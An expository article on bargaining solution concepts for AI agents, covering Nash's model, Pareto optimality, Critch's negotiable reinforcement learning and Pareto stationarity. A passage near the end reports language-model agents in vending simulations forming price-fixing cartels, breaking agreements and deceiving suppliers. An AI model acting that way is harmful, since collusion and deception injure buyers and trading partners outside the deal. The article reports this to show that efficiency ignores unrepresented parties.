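# Solution concepts for bargaining among AI agents: Pareto optimality, Pareto stationarity and fairness criteria

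## What is a bargaining problem between AI agents?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from agreeing on a joint decision but disagree about which one to choose. A buyer and a seller who both want a sale but cannot agree on the price face such a problem, as do an employer and a union, or two governments drafting a trade treaty. The modern theory starts with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which Nash reduced such situations to a few numbers and asked how much each side should expect to get.

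Economists developed bargaining theory for people, firms and states. It applies to AI systems with little change because the mathematics requires only a set of options and preferences over them, regardless of who or what has the preferences.

### The ingredients

In lecture slides on Nash's model, Osborne (2018) specifies a bargaining problem by the possible agreements, the outcome if there is no agreement, and the parties' preferences over all of these.

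The parties are the *agents*. An *agreement* is the joint decision they settle on, and the *decision space* is the set of all agreements available to them, such as every price in dollars and cents or every way of dividing a fund among fifty stocks. Each agent ranks agreements by *utility*, a number that is higher for agreements it prefers. Engineers often use *cost* instead, which is utility with the sign reversed, so each agent tries to minimize it.

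The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if the talks fail, which need not be nothing. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on EU imports while it joins. If they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside the Union, and both sides have views about how bad that would be. Kıbrıs also points out that an agreement needs every agent's consent, whereas any one agent can cause disagreement by refusing. An agreement is therefore unlikely unless it is *individually rational*, meaning that it leaves every agent at least as well off as at the disagreement point.

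Haggling over a price is the simplest case. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes it in terms of reservation prices, the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest a buyer will pay. Suppose the seller's is $40 and the buyer's is $80. Every price from $40 to $80 is then individually rational. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $15, compared with no sale. At $85, the buyer would be better off with no sale. If the seller's minimum were above the buyer's maximum, no price would be acceptable to both.

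With three or more agents, a pure bargaining problem, as Serrano (2004) defines it in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, also assumes that only the whole group can produce a gain. Two agents cannot make a profitable side deal that excludes the rest.

### Where the agents are AI systems

Software agents already negotiate for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's AI model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents first asked the employees what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded in an office chat channel without seeking further approval. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In one deal, the seller's agent asked about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Firms are also using agents to negotiate over larger sums. PYMNTS's *Procurement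 Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that agents are negotiating supplier contracts.

Nash assumed, as an idealisation, that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. In a marketplace, the seller's minimum and the buyer's budget are private, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) treats that secrecy as the central difficulty for a language model that has to sell. A theory of what the agents *should* agree on can still assume that somebody knows the utilities, but a theory of what they *will* agree on has to account for what each agent doesn't know.

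In other cases the agents don't negotiate, and a *mediator*, which may be a person or a program, picks the agreement for everyone. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) simulates a mediator that invests a shared fund for ten investors, who must all accept the same portfolio. The investors differ in their appetite for risk and in how much price history they use to judge the stocks, from the last five days to the last eight years. The mediator's choice depends on what it can find out about the investors, who may know which of two portfolios they prefer but be unable to put a number on either, or may have a number and want to keep it private.

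The third setting is the training of a single neural network to do several tasks. Engineers often do this, and a change that reduces the network's errors on one task may increase them on another. The decision space is the set of possible values for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the error on each task is one agent's cost. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, a 2022 paper by Aviv Navon and colleagues that Gupta and colleagues cite, treats the problem this way. "Agent" is shorthand here for a number that the engineers would like to keep small. There are no negotiators to reject a proposal, so the engineers must decide for themselves what counts as disagreement.

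### Two agents on a line

These settings are too complicated for checking definitions by hand, so a simple example from Gupta and colleagues is useful. Two agents must choose a number x between 0 and 1. Agent 1 has cost x² and prefers x = 0, while Agent 2 has cost (x−1)² and prefers x = 1. If they fail to agree, each has a cost of 1, so an agent's gain from an agreement is 1 minus its cost.

| Agreement x | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Gain to agent 1 | Gain to agent 2 |
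|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No cost in the table is above 1, and the same is true for values of x between those listed, so every x from 0 to 1 is individually rational. At x = 0 and x = 1, one agent neither gains nor loses.

### What is decided, and how much each agent likes it

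The first column of the table and the last two belong to different spaces. The first column lists agreements, which are points in the decision space. The last two list pairs of utilities, which are points in the *utility space*, where each agent has its own axis. The set of all utility combinations that the agents can reach by some agreement is the *feasible set*. (If one plots costs instead, the picture is the same one upside down.)

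Nash's own example shows how much information is lost in moving from trades to utilities. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. Each of the nine goods can be kept or traded, which makes 512 possible trades, and Nash assigned every good a value to each man. In one trade, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The utility space represents this trade only as the point (12, 5). Different trades can also have the same point. For example, the whip and the bat are each worth 2 to both men, so swapping one for the other in a trade leaves its point unchanged.

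Nash saw this as a virtue because he thought the graph keeps everything essential. Economists call the assumption *welfarism*. Kıbrıs explains that it requires two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point to have the same solution, however different they are physically. Critics have attacked the theory for this. A welfarist mediator allocating donor kidneys, for example, would treat patients exactly as it treats investors with the same feasible set and disagreement point.

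Another, more practical worry is that utility numbers can change while the preferences behind them do not. If agent 1's cost changes from x² to x⁴, agent 1 still ranks every pair of agreements as before. But at x = 1/2, where both agents' costs were 1/4, agent 1's cost is now 1/16. The agreement has moved in the utility space and seems to favour agent 1, though it is still halfway along the line in the decision space. Gupta and colleagues argue for reasoning in the decision space because all the agents share it, whereas each agent's cost may be on a different scale.

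### Gradients and convexity

Two pieces of mathematics recur in this subject. The *gradient* of a cost, written ∇ℓ, is the list of its slopes, one for each number that makes up the agreement. It gives the effect of a small change s in the agreement x:

ℓ(x + s) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x) · s

An agent's gradient points in the direction in which its cost rises fastest, so the agent would most like to move the opposite way. On the line, x is the only variable, so the gradients are the slopes 2x and 2(x−1). At x = 0.3 they are 0.6 and −1.4. These have opposite signs, so the agents want to move in opposite directions. A step of 0.01 to the right raises agent 1's cost by about 0.006 and lowers agent 2's by about 0.014.

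A cost is *convex* if its graph is bowl-shaped, or more exactly if a blend of two agreements never costs more than the same blend of their costs:

ℓ(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ tℓ(x) + (1−t)ℓ(y), for every t between 0 and 1

Both costs on the line are convex, so if no small step lowers an agent's cost, no large step does either. Investors' costs in the portfolio problem are also convex. A neural network's errors are generally not convex functions of its parameters, so results that rely on convexity may not hold for them.

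"Convex" has a different meaning when applied to sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex. The justification is that agents can agree to randomise. In Kıbrıs's illustration, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies may toss a coin, and each partner's utility from the toss is the average of the utilities of the two outings. Tosses with other odds give the other points between the two outcomes. Randomising can still be worse than compromising. If the two agents on the line toss a coin between x = 0 and x = 1, each expects a cost of 1/2, whereas agreeing on the midpoint would give each a cost of 1/4.

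### Axioms, or offers and counteroffers

A *solution concept* is a standard for which agreements are acceptable. In its most definite form, it is a rule that picks an outcome for every bargaining problem. The rule has to cover every problem because many of the properties one might want it to have concern how its outcomes for different problems relate. For example, two agents in exactly symmetric positions should gain equally. A more contentious property is that removing options the agents would not have chosen should leave their choice unchanged.

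Properties of this kind are called *axioms*, and the axiomatic method is to list some and work out which rules satisfy them all. There may be no such rule, or a great many. Nash found four axioms that only one rule satisfies. That rule, now known as the Nash solution, maximises the product of the agents' gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced one of the axioms and arrived at a different rule. The method can also show that an axiom is less essential than it seemed. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that Nash's rule still follows if the efficiency axiom is replaced with a strict form of individual rationality, under which each agent must gain something.

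How much this proves depends on what the rule is for. Nash read it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, but it can also be read as advice to an arbitrator. Kıbrıs notes that an axiom may be desirable in one application and inappropriate in another. A mediator would naturally treat the rule as advice. When the rule is used to predict what two shopping agents haggling over a bike will do, it is a hypothesis that could turn out false.

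The other approach is to model the negotiation itself. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes both approaches. One can derive a solution from axioms, or one can write the steps of the negotiation as moves in a game and work out how rational players would play it. The best-known game of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and the game ends when one of them accepts. If each round of delay makes the money worth 10 percent less to both, the first proposer asks for about 53 cents and the other accepts at once, because holding out would bring nothing better. This first-mover advantage shrinks as the players become more patient, and the split approaches the one that Nash's axioms select.

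So the two approaches can lead to the same solution, and Nash thought that each helps to justify the other. A model of the moves explains how agents might arrive at an agreement, but its answer may depend on details such as who moves first. Axioms ignore those details, and Serrano sees this robustness as their main attraction, but they don't explain how the agents reach an agreement or who enforces it. Serrano also warns against being too impressed when somebody finds a game that leads to a favoured solution, because a trivial game can support any solution. In that game, the players get an outcome from the solution if they all name it, and otherwise something bad happens to them.

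There is another reason to begin with axioms when the agents are language models. The agents in Project Deal bargained in ordinary English with no fixed protocol, so it is hard to list the legal moves. Even without such a list, we can ask whether the deal they reached was a good one.

### Why efficiency does not settle the matter

The least controversial axiom is efficiency, or Pareto optimality, which roughly requires that the agents not settle on an agreement if another would be better for one of them and worse for none. On the line, this rules out no x between 0 and 1, because any move to the left raises agent 2's cost and any move to the right raises agent 1's.

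The same pattern holds beyond these two cost functions. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) studied a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular market, where the two bargain over how to share the revenue. They proved that if each side's utility rises to a single peak and then falls, the efficient shares are all those between the two peaks, except any that leave one side worse off than no deal. In the example on the line, the peaks are at 0 and 1.

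The agreement x = 0, which gives agent 1 everything and agent 2 nothing, is therefore just as efficient as x = 1/2. Most people would pick 1/2, and Gupta and colleagues call it the fair choice "due to symmetry". But symmetry is a second axiom, and it selects 1/2 only because the two agents' costs are mirror images of each other. If agent 1's cost is x⁴ instead, the costs are no longer symmetric, and the agents need another principle to choose a point between 0 and 1.

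## When is an agreement Pareto optimal, and why should agents insist on it?

Economists use two versions of the efficiency axiom. The two versions differ only on agreements that could be improved for some agents without affecting the rest. Here, uᵢ(x) is agent i's utility from agreement x.

- x is *weakly Pareto optimal* if there is no feasible y with uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every agent i.
- x is *strongly Pareto optimal* if there is no feasible y with uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every agent i and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one.

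A y that is better for someone and worse for nobody *dominates* x.

Suppose a supplier's agent and a shop's agent have settled everything except the delivery day. The supplier doesn't care which day, but the shop prefers Tuesday. Tuesday gives the supplier and the shop utilities (5, 8), and Thursday gives them (5, 5). Thursday is weakly Pareto optimal because no option makes the supplier better off, but it isn't strongly Pareto optimal because Tuesday dominates it. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) call the weak version less satisfactory as a norm. The example shows why, since choosing Thursday leaves the shop three units worse off without benefiting the supplier. From here on, unqualified "Pareto optimal" means strongly Pareto optimal.

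A small payment can often break a tie like the supplier's. If the shop can pay the supplier a cent for Tuesday delivery, both strictly prefer that deal to Thursday, so Thursday is no longer even weakly optimal. Gupta and colleagues note that Pareto optimality and weak Pareto optimality also coincide when every agent's cost is strictly convex, meaning that a blend of two different agreements always costs less than the same blend of their costs. Suppose y dominates x, and the agreement halfway between them is available. Its cost to each agent is strictly below the average of the costs of x and y, which is at most the cost of x. Every agent therefore strictly prefers the halfway agreement to x, so x was not weakly optimal.

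The *Pareto frontier* is the set of utility combinations that Pareto optimal agreements produce. For the two agents on the line, it is the curve from gains of (1, 0) through (0.75, 0.75) to (0, 1).

### Only the rankings matter

Both definitions depend only on how each agent ranks the agreements. They don't compare utilities between agents or take into account how large a difference in utility is. If f is strictly increasing, f(uᵢ(y)) > f(uᵢ(x)) exactly when uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x), and the same holds for ≥, so replacing any agent's utility uᵢ with f(uᵢ) doesn't change either set of optimal agreements. For example, changing agent 1's cost on the line from x² to x⁴ changes the shape of the frontier, but every x from 0 to 1 is still Pareto optimal.

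Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* recounts that economists who wanted to add up people's utilities had trouble comparing one person's with another's. At the end of the 19th century, Vilfredo Pareto proposed a criterion that was attractive because it needed only each person's ranking of the outcomes.

### Weighted sums

A mediator can find Pareto optimal agreements by giving each agent a positive weight wᵢ and maximising the sum

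w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

To prove this, let x maximise the weighted sum, and suppose that some y dominates x. Then uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every agent i, with strict inequality for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them shows that the weighted sum is strictly larger at y than at x, which contradicts the choice of x.

If some weights are zero, the argument proves only weak optimality. With weights (1, 0), the mediator considers only the supplier's utility. Tuesday and Thursday then tie, so the mediator may pick Thursday.

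Conversely, if the feasible set is convex, every Pareto optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum with weights that are zero or more. In a two-agent problem, the points that are better for both agents than a Pareto optimal point u fill the quadrant above and to the right of u, and none of them is feasible. Because the quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and don't overlap, a straight line through u separates them. The weights are the components of a vector perpendicular to this line, pointing to the quadrant's side, so no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than u. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends upwards and rightwards without limit but lies entirely on one side of the line. With more agents, a hyperplane replaces the line.

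Some optimal agreements, though, require a weight of exactly zero. On the line, minimising w₁x² + w₂(x−1)² gives x = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Positive weights produce every x strictly between 0 and 1, but x = 0 is also optimal, and only w₂ = 0 produces it. Allowing zero weights, however, also lets in some agreements that are only weakly optimal. Che and colleagues solve this problem with a sequence of maximisations. The mediator maximises one weighted sum, perhaps with some zero weights, then breaks ties by maximising another, and continues until a final round in which every weight is positive. They proved that, when the feasible set is closed and convex, a utility combination is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives some such sequence, and that there never need to be more rounds than agents. In the delivery example, a second round with positive weights picks Tuesday.

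### Three contracts and a coin

Without convexity, weighted sums can miss agreements altogether. Suppose two agents must choose among three contracts.

| Contract | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

B is Pareto optimal, since agent 2 would lose four units in a move to A and agent 1 would lose four in a move to C. But B does not maximise any weighted sum. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, B scores 4, A scores 10w₁ and C scores 10w₂. At least one of the weights is 1/2 or more, so either A or C scores at least 5. A mediator that tries one set of weights after another will switch between A and C and never propose the compromise, B.

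If the agents can toss a fair coin between A and C, however, each expects a utility of 5, and the toss dominates B. Allowing lotteries fills in the inward dent in the frontier at B. Whether B is Pareto optimal therefore depends on whether the agents can randomise, so we must specify which agreements are feasible before applying the definition.

It also depends on how the agents feel about risk. Taking the square root of every number in the table changes A, B and C to roughly (3.2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3.2), but leaves each agent's ranking of the three contracts unchanged. The coin toss is now worth about 1.6 to each agent, which is less than B. The invariance result still holds, because once tosses are among the available agreements, an agent's ranking covers them too, and taking the root of each prize changes that ranking. (Taking the root of each toss's overall value would not.) A mediator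 who knows only how the agents rank A, B and C therefore cannot tell whether the toss dominates B.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that a group should never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. If a rational arbitrator values a toss at the average of its outcomes, the toss can't be worth more than the better one. Peitler therefore proposes an axiom under which anything the group selects when it can't randomise must remain a permissible choice when it can. Combined with Pareto optimality, the axiom rules out B even for agents who have no coin, so the arbitrator has to impose A or C outright. This is a heavy burden on whoever gets nothing. Peitler replies that fairness requires equal consideration for each agent, and that the toss appeals partly because people like a visibly even-handed procedure. He suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in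 secret.

Another difficulty is that once the coin has landed, the loser has 0 and would much rather have B. The toss is therefore an improvement only if something holds the loser to the result.

### Agents who disagree about the odds

The agents in the last example agreed that the coin was fair. When agents disagree about probabilities, they can find agreements that both like even better.

Suppose two agents have a prize to divide, and each values a share in proportion to its size. An equal split gives each agent half. A coin is about to land, and agent 1 thinks the chance of heads is 0.9, while agent 2 thinks it is 0.1. If they agree that agent 1 takes the whole prize on heads and agent 2 takes it on tails, each expects 0.9 of the prize, so the bet dominates the equal split.

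Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this implies for a machine that two parties own jointly, such as a household robot or an AI system that two nations share. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90 percent sure they will show it as green. Neither cares about the colour. By their own estimates, each expects a utility of 27 from a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

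A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities can't carry out this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is above 2/3, she gets the cake whatever its colour. If her share is below 1/3, Bob gets it, and in between they share it. Ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 don't help, because either Alice or Bob then expects at most 20.

The trouble is that the robot applies the weights too late. When Alice and Bob choose the policy, they haven't seen the cake, and a Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ one under Bob's. Alice's expectation is itself a sum over the colours, in which she multiplies her utility for each colour by the probability she gives it. So in the part of the total that depends on what the robot does on seeing some observation o, the utilities carry the weights

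w₁P₁(o) for Alice and w₂P₂(o) for Bob.

If the two start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's share of the total weight is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. Critch proved that the same rule applies to a long series of decisions. At every step, a Pareto optimal policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to everything observed so far. If the parties have the same beliefs, the factors are equal and the ratio stays fixed. This special case is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which supports fixed weights.

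Critch's theorem uses the weak definition of optimality and assumes that the machine can randomise between policies, which makes the feasible set convex. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the geometric part of the theorem for the strong definition but still allows zero weights. The delivery example shows that this version isn't quite right.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed, while the other wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five fails. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1.25 (1/0.8). After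 eight in a row, that ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and would have stayed there.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the second principal's expected reward changed as events unfolded. It fell sharply when the agent began to favor the first principal, and they note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell raise the same worry about contracts, which can contain bets that neither side thinks of as bets. For example, a company that expects a product to fail may willingly give away its royalties, then regret the deal if the product sells.

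### Spurious unanimity

In the coin example, the two agents together expect 1.8 prizes, but there is only one, so their true expected shares add up to 1 whatever the chance of heads. The cake example is worse because the bet can leave both agents worse off, in expectation, than sharing. If the true chance of red is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1−p) to Bob, while sharing is worth 20 to each. The bet can't be worth 20 or more to both, so no single estimate of p makes it better than sharing for both of them. For any p strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, both would do better to share.

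Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. His essay *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, and half because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge if everyone agrees, and everyone has agreed. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build. The organisation should have its own reasons for thinking the bridge a good idea, but it can draw them only from the people's reasons, which contradict each other. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident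 of winning.

Mongin considers counting unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities as well as on the outcomes they want, but finds a problem even with this repair. Suppose an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. Both then say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who drew a white ball would think so, because the other ball was probably black. An onlooker who hears both answers should therefore conclude that both drew white and that the number is two, which is even. The two people agree on the probability but are both wrong, and they would change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

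Critch's theorem avoids the urn problem by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't wish to revise their own. Critch concedes that this is unrealistic when Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. In that case, she should learn from him or buy the information before she bets against him.

If the disagreement does survive full discussion, I think the answer depends on who is deciding.

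Two parties who bet with their own property have consented to the deal, and Mongin distinguishes the authority of people's joint decisions from that of their preferences. A mediator that infers the agents' preferences and imposes the bet lacks this consent, so it would have to defend a policy that nobody with consistent beliefs could judge better for both.

Mongin had also proved a related impossibility theorem. Suppose an observer has consistent probabilities and utilities and respects every strict preference that the individuals share. If the individuals' beliefs and tastes differ enough, the observer must copy either the probabilities or the utilities of one individual. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes such impossibility theorems, including those for people with vague probabilities, to spurious unanimity.

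### What a dominated agreement wastes

When beliefs are not in dispute, agents should insist on Pareto optimality because a dominated agreement can be replaced by one that someone prefers and nobody opposes. Suppose a shop prefers Tuesday delivery to Thursday and its supplier is indifferent. A mediator that chooses Thursday can't justify the choice to the shop by pointing to the supplier's interests, because the supplier has none at stake. Switching to Tuesday doesn't require deciding whose utility matters more, so people who disagree about almost everything else in ethics can accept the argument.

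This argument supports moving from one agreement to another that dominates it, but people sometimes use it to favor any efficient agreement over any inefficient one. If the agents can toss a coin, contract B is dominated and contract A is not. The argument then supports moving from B to the toss, but it gives agent 2 no reason to move from B to A, since agent 2 gets 4 from B and nothing from A.

The argument also depends on people preferring what is good for them. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, rejects the Pareto principle as "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer to what is good overall, and the two can differ. Mongin's example is a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him. Software that bargains for people may also misunderstand their preferences. The agents in Project Deal worked from what employees had told them at the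 start, and if an agent had misunderstood its employee, a trade that both agents ranked highly could still have been bad for that person.

Even where the argument applies in full, it rules out very few agreements when interests conflict, and on the line it rules out none. Critch illustrates this with two nations that share an AI system. A policy of serving the first nation and ignoring the second is Pareto optimal, but no one would expect the second nation to agree to it. Individual rationality rules that policy out if the second nation could do better alone, but choosing among the remaining policies requires a fairness criterion.

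### People who are not party to the agreement

Pareto optimality depends only on the utilities of the agents included in the problem. Suppose two sellers' agents run vending machines on the same street, and a bottle of water costs each seller $1. At a price of $2, each seller sells 50 bottles and makes a $50 profit. At $3, each sells 40 and makes $80, and no other price earns them more. For the sellers, $3 dominates $2. An agent built to refuse dominated agreements would therefore insist on fixing the price.

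The higher price hurts the buyers, since eighty of them spend an extra dollar and another twenty go without. If the buyers' utilities are included, $3 no longer dominates $2. If the buyers can also make payments as a group, they can pay the sellers $70 to keep the price at $2. This leaves both groups better off than the cartel does, because the higher price gains the sellers only $60 between them and costs the buyers at least $80. The cartel price is efficient only because the buyers aren't represented in the bargaining.

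Language-model agents have made such deals in simulations by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, competing against other models' vending machines, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in another simulation, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

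Each member of these cartels could gain by quietly undercutting the rest, as is usual in cartels. According to Vending Times, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in one test and soon sold below it, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the most money. But in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three newer models fixed prices, although all three deceived their suppliers.

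## When is an agreement Pareto stationary, and when does that make it Pareto optimal?

Proving that an agreement is Pareto optimal requires comparing it with every other available agreement, and there may be infinitely many. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a weaker condition, Pareto stationarity, which depends only on the agents' gradients at that agreement.

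An agreement x is *Pareto stationary* if there are weights β₁, …, βₙ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that

β₁∇ℓ₁(x) + β₂∇ℓ₂(x) + … + βₙ∇ℓₙ(x) = 0.

On the line, where agent 1's cost is x² and agent 2's is (x−1)², the gradients at x = 0.3 are 0.6 and −1.4. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 balance them, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × (−1.4) = −0.42. The weights 1−x and x do the same for every x from 0 to 1, so all of these agreements are stationary. If the agents could also choose x = 1.2, the gradients there would be 2.4 and 0.4. No weights could balance those, because moving left would lower both agents' costs.

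With two or more variables, the agents' gradients can point in many directions. Suppose that agents for three delivery companies are choosing the site of a shared depot. Company A's premises are at (0, 0), B's at (4, 0) and C's at (0, 4), and each company's cost is the squared distance from its premises to the depot. Each company's gradient is then twice the arrow from its premises to the site. At (1, 1), the three gradients are (2, 2), (−6, 2) and (2, −6), and they cancel when weighted by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In general, the weighted gradients cancel exactly when the site is the average of the three premises with the same weights. The stationary sites therefore fill the triangle whose corners are the premises.

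### Either a direction or a set of weights

At (3, 3), outside the triangle, the gradients are (6, 6), (−2, 6) and (6, −2), and no weights make them cancel. But there is a move that all three companies would welcome, since a short step towards (2, 2) brings the depot closer to each of them. This is an instance of Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities. At any agreement x, exactly one of the following is true:

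- There is a direction v that lowers every agent's cost at first order, meaning that ∇ℓᵢ(x) · v < 0 for every agent i.
- There are weights that make x Pareto stationary.

These can't both be true. If the weighted gradients add up to zero, so do the weighted slopes βᵢ∇ℓᵢ(x) · v. But if every slope is negative, any weighted average of them is negative too.

To see that at least one is true, consider the *convex hull* of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the tips of the gradients. If the hull contains the origin, x is stationary. If it doesn't, let g be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. Then ∇ℓᵢ(x) · g ≥ g · g for every agent i, because otherwise moving slightly from g toward ∇ℓᵢ(x) would give a point of the hull nearer to the origin. Since g isn't the origin, g · g is positive,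 so every agent's cost falls in the direction −g. For the depot at (3, 3), g is (2, 2), and −g points straight at the triangle.

Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, uses Gordan's theorem to show that defining Pareto stationarity by the weights is equivalent to defining it by the absence of a direction that helps everyone. Papers that use the second definition usually call the condition *Pareto criticality*.

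### Where the condition comes from

The geometric argument is older than its use for several agents. In *Extremum Problems with Inequalities as Subsidiary Conditions*, John (1948) studied the minimum of a single cost under many constraints. At the minimum, no direction lowers the cost while moving away from the edge of every binding constraint. John concluded that the origin lies in the convex hull of the relevant gradients, and used this to study the smallest sphere enclosing a given set. If we replace the constraints with other agents' costs, the same reasoning gives Pareto stationarity.

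The mathematician Stephen Smale applied the idea to economics in 1973, after discussions with the economist Gerard Debreu. In *Global Analysis and Economics*, a reprint of that work, Smale (1975) considered people who exchange goods through "a sequence of small trades", each benefiting everyone, and asked where the trading could stop. He called the set of stopping points the critical Pareto set, and its members are the Pareto stationary points. Economists usually assumed that preferences were convex, and Smale wanted a theory that relied less on this assumption.

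Later work developed algorithms for finding points that satisfy the condition. Fliege and Svaiter's *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (2000) gave methods that converge to points satisfying first-order conditions of this kind without requiring weights for the costs to be chosen beforehand. In 2012, Jean-Antoine Désidéri published an algorithm that finds the vector g from the proof above and steps in the opposite direction. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, trace that method back through Fliege and Svaiter to a 1980 paper by Mukai, and call stationarity the standard measure of performance in the field.

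### Every interior optimum is stationary

Suppose x is not stationary and lies in the interior of the decision space, so the agents can move a little way from it in any direction. By Gordan's theorem, some direction v lowers every cost to first order. A step of length t in that direction changes agent i's cost by t∇ℓᵢ(x) · v, which is negative, plus an error that shrinks faster than t. Each agent's cost therefore falls whenever t is below some threshold. A step shorter than the smallest of these thresholds lowers every cost, so x is not even weakly Pareto optimal.

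It follows that every weakly Pareto optimal agreement in the interior is stationary. Every strongly Pareto optimal agreement in the interior is also stationary, since strong optimality implies weak optimality. The argument requires the costs to be smooth, but they don't need to be convex.

### On the boundary

The argument can fail if x is on the edge of the decision space, because the step might leave that space. Suppose two agents must choose x between 0 and 1, but their ideal values are x = 2 and x = 3, with costs (x−2)² and (x−3)². Both prefer a larger x, so the best available agreement for both is x = 1. The gradients there are −2 and −4, so no weighted average of them is zero. A mediator that invests a fund faces similar limits if it can't hold a negative amount of a stock.

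The condition on a boundary should therefore consider only moves that the agents can make. If the decision space is convex, x is stationary when there are weights such that

(β₁∇ℓ₁(x) + … + βₙ∇ℓₙ(x)) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible y.

The inequality means that no feasible move lowers the weighted sum of the costs to first order. The agreement x = 1 satisfies it because the weighted gradient is negative there and the only feasible moves are negative too, so they raise the weighted sum. At an interior point the agents can move in any direction, so the inequality can hold only if the weighted gradient is zero, as in the original definition.

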